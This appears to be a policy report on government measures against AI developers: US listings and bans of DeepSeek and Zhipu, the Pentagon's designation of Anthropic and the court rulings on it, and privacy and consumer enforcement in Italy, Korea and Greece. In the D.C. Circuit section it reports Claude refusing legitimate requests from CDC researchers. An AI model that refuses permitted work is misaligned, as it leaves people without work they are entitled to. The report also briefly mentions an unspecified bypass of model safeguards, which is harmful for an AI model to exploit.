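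The Entity List comes closest to interfering with such contact, because it covers unpublished technical knowledge as well as goods. In May 2019, soon after Commerce listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the engineering association IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after Commerce clarified the rules. American firms also held back in technical standards meetings where Huawei took part, until Commerce issued an exemption in June 2020. If officials want safety researchers to keep talking to a listed AI lab, they should issue a similar exemption when they list it.

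Blocking sanctions would go further by freezing a firm's assets within US jurisdiction and generally forbidding Americans from having any dealings with it. In July 2026 Bessent warned that these sanctions remained an option against Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

### DeepSeek in the United States

The US restricted DeepSeek agency by agency. The Pentagon's IT agency moved to block its models in January 2025, and bureaus of the Commerce Department banned it from staff devices that March, as BOL News reports in *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*.

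Congress then put restrictions into the annual defence law of December 2025. One provision gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*). Steptoe dates an exclusion order for the intelligence agencies to the same month, and may be referring to this provision.

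The Pentagon's provision, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, is broader. It gave the department 30 days to order the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. Contractors may not use such AI in work for the Pentagon, though the secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, military operations and critical functions. The secretary also had to consider a similar ban on AI from any company that is based in China or appears on certain government lists, including the Entity List. One designation can therefore lead to another, and a developer may have to persuade several agencies to lift its designations.

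Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then signed the order for civilian agencies on 24 July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), although CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. The government published the order on 20 October. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. Private businesses and individuals may still use them, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

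The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued FASCSA orders against DeepSeek, without giving reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) finds that the civilian order is broader because it includes products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's technology. Contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied such a product or used one in a federal contract. If they find one, they have three business days to report it (Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors*, 2026).

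Lawyers disagree about how broad the ban is. Steptoe writes that vendors must keep DeepSeek out of their own operations and IT systems. Legal 500 describes a narrower ban, on what contractors provide to civilian agencies or use in performing contracts for them. The narrower reading fits the underlying regulation better. It is also unclear whether a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs counts as developed with DeepSeek's technology. Steptoe expects companies interested in federal business to avoid DeepSeek's open models for any purpose, which would be a sensible precaution given the uncertainty.

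Mullin's reasons apply more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to its weights. He wrote that the company stores data on servers in China, where the government can demand access, and that employees' prompts could reveal sensitive information. But an American company that runs the weights on its own servers doesn't have to send DeepSeek any data. Mullin also cited security flaws. Hidden flaws in a model could justify banning the weights too, but the published research he relied on concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. CyberScoop notes that some of his privacy concerns would apply equally to other Chinese and American models.

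Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, for example because removal would disrupt a critical function. Counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before publication. Agencies presumably knew of the order by then, but a contractor that first heard of it in October was too late to ask its agency to apply.

The Secretary of Homeland Security must review the order every year, but DeepSeek has few ways to influence the outcome. It could fix its app or store foreign users' data elsewhere, but much of the government's case is based on Chinese law, which DeepSeek can't change.

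Congress is working on further AI rules for the intelligence agencies. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, has a separate title on AI.

### The listing that Washington held back

The government has been more hesitant about the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that in 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Trump administration then held back the listings because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. Commerce had still not announced a DeepSeek listing by late November 2026, when it added Megaspeed.

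The Reuters report shows that relations with China delayed the listing, but not that American negotiators offered Beijing the delay in exchange for something. Still, Washington has approved the listing and Beijing wants to prevent it, so negotiators could use it as a bargaining chip. The two governments have already bargained over this list. In September 2025 Commerce extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. That November it suspended the extension for a year, as part of a deal in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths.

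DeepSeek's own conduct matters less under these conditions. Even if it published a safety policy and answered every letter from a regulator, the listing would still depend largely on the trade talks. American officials would have trouble offering to keep the company off the list in exchange for safety concessions, because the president might prefer to trade the listing for soybean purchases.

The procurement orders are a milder alternative, since they deprive DeepSeek of some customers without cutting off its supplies. Even so, Mullin's order was not published until after President Trump met President Xi in September. There is no public evidence that the meeting caused the delay.

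### Zhipu AI's signature and its listing

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, was the only Chinese firm among them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, on the grounds that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

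Commerce listed Zhipu because it judged that the company was contributing to a foreign military, not because Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments. Those commitments concern how a company manages dangerous capabilities, and a lab can do that well while still aiding a military. Even so, another Chinese lab deciding whether to sign will notice that signing gave Zhipu no visible protection. It might still sign to reassure customers or to take part in international discussions, but it would be unwise to count on better treatment from Washington.

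It is hard to tell whether the listing weakened Zhipu's commitment. Signatories were due to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025, a month after the listing. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies that year. Zhipu wasn't among them, but neither was Mistral, a French signatory that no government had listed.

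Governments could reduce the confusion by telling companies, when inviting them to sign, which later measures a signature will and won't affect. American officials could have told Zhipu that safety commitments have no bearing on export controls. That would have made signing less attractive, but it would have prevented other labs from seeing the listing as a broken bargain.

### What happens to firms after a listing

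Researchers struggle to measure how the Entity List affects the firms on it. The Commerce Department tends to list technically ambitious companies, and Beijing often supports the same companies, so their research might have grown without the listing. Many are also private and publish little.

The effects on American suppliers are easier to measure. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, followed suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the government had not targeted, and did not replace them with customers at home or in friendly countries. Their shares lost about $130 billion in total, and their profits, employment and bank lending fell. A listing therefore works partly by making suppliers cautious, and it hurts companies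 in the listing country even when the target adapts.

Huawei is the best-documented target, and its annual reports allow a before-and-after comparison, though without a control group. Its revenue kept growing in the first year after its listing in May 2019 and reached 891 billion yuan in 2020. It fell to 637 billion in 2021, after the United States extended the controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone business. By 2024 revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan. Annual research spending rose from 132 billion yuan in 2019 to 180 billion in 2024, or from 15% to 21% of revenue. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, sooner than many American officials had expected.

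Huawei's experience supports McGuire's emphasis on foreign-made chips, since the ordinary listing did little visible damage until Washington cut off the company's access to them. It also suggests that a company with enough money and state support can endure several poor years and outlast a severe restriction.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a smaller company but a more relevant case. Its revenue more than doubled in 2025, the first year after the United States added it to the Entity List. In January 2026 it sold shares to the public in Hong Kong, although it was still making heavy losses, and released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. Steptoe reports that American officials describe Zhipu and Moonshot as only weeks behind the frontier, though Barry's tests of Zhipu's later GLM-5.3 found a lag of months on cyber skills. Being on the Entity List did not stop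 Zhipu from building strong models or finding investors. It may well have slowed the company down, but nobody can observe how Zhipu would have done with unrestricted access to American chips.

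## What happened when the United States designated Anthropic?

Huawei, Zhipu and DeepSeek are foreign companies that American officials suspect of serving a rival power. In March 2026 the Pentagon used its supply-chain powers against an American company, Anthropic, while Pentagon staff were using its Claude models for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) later set out the undisputed facts.

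### Two restrictions in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for classified projects, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies received contracts with the same ceiling, according to Harris and Cho's Congressional Research Service paper, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

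Anthropic gave its military customers a looser usage policy than its commercial ones. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these two limits.

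In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Secretary of War Pete Hegseth narrowed Michael's room to compromise by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

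Amodei had a separate reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits beyond those in the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor that can withhold critical technology, alter it or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

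Michael also cited two incidents. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. The first incident is better evidence for the Pentagon's view, since an officer who needs an exception during an operation may not have time to wait for one.

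On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which would let the government treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

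### The directive and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added a much broader ban that barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic. He also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

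Officials wrote the formal justification afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. The determination rested on both statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its purchases, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and FASCSA. Michael wrote that a manageable business negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat. He cited the contract terms, the "approval role" he believed Anthropic wanted, its questions about the operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He warned that the Pentagon would be operating a black box under a hostile party's control, and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a battle.

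Anthropic can't do that. It has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Government lawyers later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. This is harder to rule out, because tests don't reveal everything a model might do in use. But many suppliers of military software could tamper with an update in the same way, and the government produced no evidence that its testing would miss such a change.

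Civilian agencies quickly obeyed the president. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended Anthropic's models on the Friday of the announcement, and the personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the State Department also cut ties with Anthropic. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

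### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one of them in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear a challenge under FASCSA. The other, in San Francisco, challenged the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252. On 26 March Lin blocked all three for the duration of the case. Her order left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by any lawful means (Lin, 2026). Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

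In her final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She relied largely on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance, "sanctimonious rhetoric" and corporate virtue-signalling, and Michael had listed its conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. The timing also supported her finding, because the Pentagon had never recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public, and the announcements came a day after Amodei's statement.

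The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years while giving the company high security clearances. Government lawyers had also undermined this reply by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin concluded that on this theory the company would have faced the measures even if it had signed.

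She also held that section 3252 didn't fit the facts. The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as referring to covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and she found no sign that Hegseth had done so. Under the Pentagon's regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract. Anthropic also received no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them before the measures took effect.

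The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, and its lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because its lawyers had barely argued it. Lin cancelled the section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it.

### The ruling in Washington

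The FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war with Iran. The judges also said in the order, which Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes, that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges, and they agreed to hear the case quickly.

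The panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, with Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao in the majority. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Much of the ruling concerned the word "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the other verbs in the list show that Congress had hostile actors in mind. The majority gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary sense, to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and considered what Anthropic does, not why. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic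 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

On this reading, Anthropic could be a risk simply because it trains Claude, can supply new versions and has its own views on what the model should do. According to Steptoe, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. Still, the refusals show that a developer's safety choices can unintentionally interfere with legitimate government work.

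Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote FASCSA to deal with "nefarious actors" who deliberately and deceptively subvert systems. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk, and even a certain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) gives examples of contractors the definition might cover, such as a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills.

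### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who might "subvert" a system, while FASCSA refers to anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit did not dispute that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. A later court could accept both interpretations.

The two courts' rulings on speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the company had engaged in protected speech but saw no causal link between that speech and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Both courts considered much the same events, but Lin was also judging the president's post and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which contained the angriest language and the penalties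 hardest to justify as procurement. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion that looks more like an ordinary decision not to buy.

Lin also saw no emergency that could excuse the lack of advance notice. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute, and it thought letting the company respond after the designation was fair enough.

The judges' backgrounds may have played some part in their decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that President Biden appointed Lin and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

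The Pentagon can currently remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of work done for the department. It cannot use section 3252 against Anthropic or forbid contractors to deal with the company on unrelated business. Its exact demands on contractors remain unclear. By 19 October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the federal contracting database, a step that Steptoe considers necessary for applying the exclusion broadly. It had also suggested that contractors could not use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a federal contract, a restriction that may go beyond what FASCSA allows.

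On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance for the court to settle (Foretek, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this request has a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the novelty of the issues.

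### The export controls of June 2026

While both cases were pending, the Commerce Department also restricted Anthropic, using a different tool. On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations. On 12 June the department ordered it to keep both models from "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, as Harris and Cho recount. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. It probably had no quick way to block only foreign nationals, because a company that sells access online seldom knows its users' nationality, and an American customer's staff may include foreigners.

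The order reportedly concerned a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic had refused to act on the problem. One complaint was that the government never formally stated what the company had done wrong. After talks at the Commerce Department, officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made both models available again.

For those 18 days, the June order affected Anthropic's customers more than the Pentagon's designation had. The designation limited what the government and its contractors could use, while the order cut off every user's access to the company's newest models. The order also ended much sooner, without a court ruling. The talks may have helped end it, but their terms are not public, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed its safeguards in return. If the government really did not identify a breach, other developers can't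 tell what to avoid.

Commerce issued the order ten days after President Trump had called for a voluntary framework under which the government and companies would evaluate frontier models together. That sequence could discourage a developer from joining, since cooperating on testing might not protect it from a sudden order. A developer could also conclude that officials who had already tested its model would be less likely to act in haste. Anthropic's shutdown and the quick reversal do not show which reaction is more common.

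### Talking to a company the government had excluded

Michael's email of 4 March was the first of many contacts after the designation. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites press reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose FASCSA designation of Anthropic was in force.

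The government also kept using Claude Gov, the version built for national security customers, after designating Anthropic. Some continued use was unsurprising because Hegseth had ordered a transition of up to six months and the military was at war. But his order left the Pentagon relying, in wartime, on a product it had officially called a national security risk. The D.C. Circuit described the government's continuing work with Anthropic as limited, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubts that it was.

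Lin thought this contact was inconsistent with any real fear of sabotage, because if Michael believed that Anthropic was hostile, he would hardly have tried to close a deal with it two days after saying so. Her argument is persuasive about Michael's email, but less so about Mythos. A government can reasonably trust a company to help find flaws in civilian software without wanting to depend on its model in combat. Officials could have made that defense if they had limited the exclusion to combat systems from the start. Instead, President Trump told agencies with no role in national security to drop Claude, and then several parts of the government asked for Anthropic's help.

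The contact didn't give Anthropic a clear way to resume working with the Pentagon either. Michael's emails implied that the right contract language would end the dispute, but the government's lawyers later based the designation on a lack of trust, and it wasn't clear that any clause could restore that trust. Anthropic asked the Pentagon to reconsider, but the company's answers did not change Hegseth's findings. Although Anthropic had people to talk to, it had not been given delisting terms, the stated conditions under which a government will lift a designation.

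### What the designation cost

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company put its run-rate revenue, an annual figure projected from recent sales, at $14 billion in February and over $47 billion in May. The contract's annual value was at most 0.7% of the February figure and 0.2% of the May figure.

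Anthropic was more worried about its other customers. It told the court that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. These are Anthropic's own estimates, made as a party to the lawsuit, though the government did not rebut them. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival's model in non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors stopped using Claude, while others waited to see how the dispute would end.

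Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the announcements. Some people deleted ChatGPT after its maker, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon. On 1 June, with the FASCSA designation still in force, Anthropic filed documents for a proposed public share offering.

The revenue figures do not prove that designation does little harm. Lin's injunction blocked the president's order and the ban on contractors after about five weeks, before most firms had decided how to respond. She gave little weight to Anthropic's growth after that date for the same reason. Demand for AI was also rising quickly, and the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. But the FASCSA designation was in force the whole time, so the figures do suggest that a developer with a large commercial business can withstand exclusion from one department's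 purchases.

The dispute also affected companies outside it. Trade associations told the court that their members had suffered cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and didn't know how to treat products built with help from Anthropic's models. A group of 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Such fears are hard to measure, and legal briefs tend to stress them.

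The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. By 1 May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI models and services on classified systems. The agencies that wanted Mythos a few weeks earlier presumably had fewer alternatives, which may be why they kept talking to Anthropic.

### A domestic supplier in a dispute over terms

Anthropic was an unusual target for exclusion. It had broken no AI regulation, it was willing to sell, and it had offered to help its customer leave. The government wanted fewer restrictions on the model, while regulators dealing with DeepSeek or Grok generally want more. The case therefore can't show whether designation makes a reckless developer more careful.

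American companies also have better legal protection than most foreign ones. Lin said that the usual targets of section 3252 are foreign actors without a constitutional right to due process. The difference is smaller for foreign firms with enough of a presence in the United States. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, should have received notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon put it on the list of Chinese military companies. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected the procedure, whereas Lin cancelled Anthropic's section 3252 designation.

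The Pentagon did not get the clause it wanted. Amodei refused it before the deadline and did not back down after the designation. He could hold out partly because the Pentagon accounted for little of Anthropic's revenue. A start-up that sold mainly to the military would have found it much harder to refuse, and might have signed before anyone outside the negotiations heard of the dispute.

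## What have regulators obtained by blocking developers and by negotiating with them?

Within three weeks in early 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it and told South Korea's that the company had given too little thought to Korean law. The Italian authority ordered a block that was still in force a year later. The Korean authority persuaded DeepSeek to suspend downloads, and the app was back in Korean stores by the end of April.

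Unlike the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, these cases can help to show whether exclusion or negotiation makes a developer more careful.

### The block in Italy

The Italian authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, after a complaint from the consumer group Altroconsumo. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* reports that the authority gave the company 20 days to reply. DeepSeek replied the next day, and the authority issued its order on 30 January.

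DeepSeek could have easily fixed several of the faults listed in the order. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of personal data, and the company had no representative in the EU. Storing users' data in China was much harder to fix, since DeepSeek has no premises anywhere else. Disobeying the order could bring criminal penalties and fines, but Garante privacy did not state what would end the block. It called the limit "definitive" and also described it as an urgent step while the investigation continued. D'Ottavio reads the order as lasting until DeepSeek has fixed all the critical problems. That reading is sensible, but the company would still have to guess how much would be enough.

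Italy's block on DeepSeek has never worked well. DeepSeek had already removed its app from Italian app stores when the order came, but people who had installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the chatbot through a web browser. The privacy authority wrote to an association of internet providers, which doesn't include the largest ones, to point out the violation. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* explains that the authority couldn't require providers to cut off access, because Italian law allows such orders against pirated football and illegal betting but not for breaches of privacy. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials at Italy's competition authority typed a greeting into DeepSeek while gathering evidence for a separate case, and the chatbot replied in Italian.

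DeepSeek changed some of what the order had criticised. On 14 February it published a new privacy policy with a section for Europe, which gave a legal basis for each use of data and disclosed that the servers were in China. In May it appointed a representative in Vienna. By then authorities in about a dozen other European countries were also asking questions, so the changes can't be attributed to Italy alone. Despite these changes, the block was still in force on 29 January 2026, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). The company still stored Europeans' data in China and offered them no alternative. Christakis adds in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that it had not explained what access the Chinese authorities might have.

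The same authority had handled ChatGPT differently. It temporarily banned the chatbot in March 2023 over similar faults, and about two weeks later it listed the changes OpenAI had to make for the ban to end. OpenAI improved its privacy notices and let users keep their conversations out of training, and the service returned about four weeks after the ban. The authority still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for its earlier conduct, and OpenAI appealed.

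### The settlement in Italy

Italy's competition authority (AGCM), which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 and made it public on 16 June. It alleged that DeepSeek did not properly warn people about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that AI models sometimes produce.

DeepSeek seems to have done little about the case for almost five months. The authority's decision, AGCM (2025), records no step by the company until 27 August, when it asked to see the file. It offered commitments on 15 September, attended a hearing the next day, and answered the authority's original questions a week later. After DeepSeek had revised its offer twice, the authority accepted it on 16 December and made it binding. The authority did not fine the company or find that it had broken the law.

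DeepSeek had been showing Italian users the English line "Generated by AI, for reference only". It agreed to replace this with a permanent Italian notice under the chat box, telling users always to check the answers because they may be inaccurate. Similar notices would appear on the sign-up page and inside answers on medical, legal and financial subjects. DeepSeek also agreed to translate its terms of use into Italian, which AGCM described as the first national version of the site. It promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data more carefully, training its models further on specialised questions and answers, and giving them access to current information.

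DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments and 120 days to report that it had done so. The commitments have no end date. If DeepSeek breaks them, the authority can reopen the case and fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches it can suspend the business for up to 30 days. By 30 April 2026, permanent notices had appeared below the chat windows, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

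DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is the most ambitious of its commitments and the hardest to enforce. PPC Land (2026) points out that the company must report that it has taken the promised measures but doesn't have to show that its models make fewer errors.

Italy's data protection authority has forbidden DeepSeek to process the personal data of people in Italy. The other Italian authority requires it to recognise Italian internet addresses and show those users Italian terms, which arguably involves processing personal data. DeepSeek can only carry out its commitments by running the service that the data protection authority tried to stop. A third body, the communications regulator AGCom, claimed that the matter fell under the EU's law on online services and reserved the right to act on its own. Settling with one regulator may therefore give a developer much less protection from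 further action than it expected, which makes settling less attractive.

### The suspension in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek appointed a Korean agent on 10 February and offered to cooperate. The commission expected the repairs to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app before fixing it. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, and Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the service would return once it met Korean law. People who already had the app could still use it, and anyone could use the website. So in practice the Korean suspension restricted DeepSeek about as much as the Italian block did.

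DeepSeek made several changes during the suspension. On 17 March it gave users a way to keep their prompts out of training, and on 28 March it submitted a privacy policy in Korean. Investigators had found that it was sending the full text of users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, without telling users or getting their consent. The company stopped new transfers on 10 April. It also introduced age checks and fixed security flaws.

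The commission published its findings on 24 April, and downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped. At that point the commission still could not confirm that the prompts already sent to Volcano had been deleted. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, DeepSeek accepted the recommendations only in part. Christakis and Raj, however, write that the company accepted them and that they then became legally binding. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

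The commission gave up some of its leverage by allowing downloads to resume before verifying that the prompts had been deleted, although it could still order another suspension. But a developer may lose interest in cooperating if a regulator withholds the whole reward until every item is complete.

Korea's government also kept DeepSeek off official devices, as several other governments did. This protected the government's own information while a different agency worked with the company to make the product safer for the public.

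### Why DeepSeek treated the two countries differently

Christakis and Raj offer three explanations. The Korean commission had a record of tough enforcement, and in an earlier case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, it had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law also made foreign firms more accountable through local representatives. Finally, South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country did.

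The first explanation is plausible, because an order to destroy a model would hurt an AI company more than most fines. The second fits the dates poorly, because Korea tightened its rule on local representatives in April 2025, two months after DeepSeek had appointed its agent. The third is a reasonable guess about the company's plans.

DeepSeek was also small, reportedly with fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, the model that made it famous. Regulators on several continents wrote to it within days. Christakis and Raj accept that some of its failures in Europe may have come from a lack of staff rather than a strategy.

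The order of events makes it harder to credit the regulators' methods for their different results. DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied to it before Italy imposed its block, and it had offered to cooperate before Korea recommended a suspension. Each authority may have been responding to DeepSeek's position. If DeepSeek had told the Koreans that their law did not apply, they might have blocked it too. The comparison therefore can't show that Italy would have got Korea's results by using Korea's approach.

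### A narrow order in Greece and a broad request in Berlin

Greece's data protection authority asked for much less than Italy's. On 21 May 2025 it ruled that EU data protection law applied to DeepSeek and ordered the company to appoint an EU representative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority issued interim ruling in investigation into DeepSeek*. Digital Policy Alert also records that DeepSeek reported the appointment on 28 May and that the authority closed its investigation the next day. The Italian authority had listed the lack of an EU representative among its findings four months earlier.

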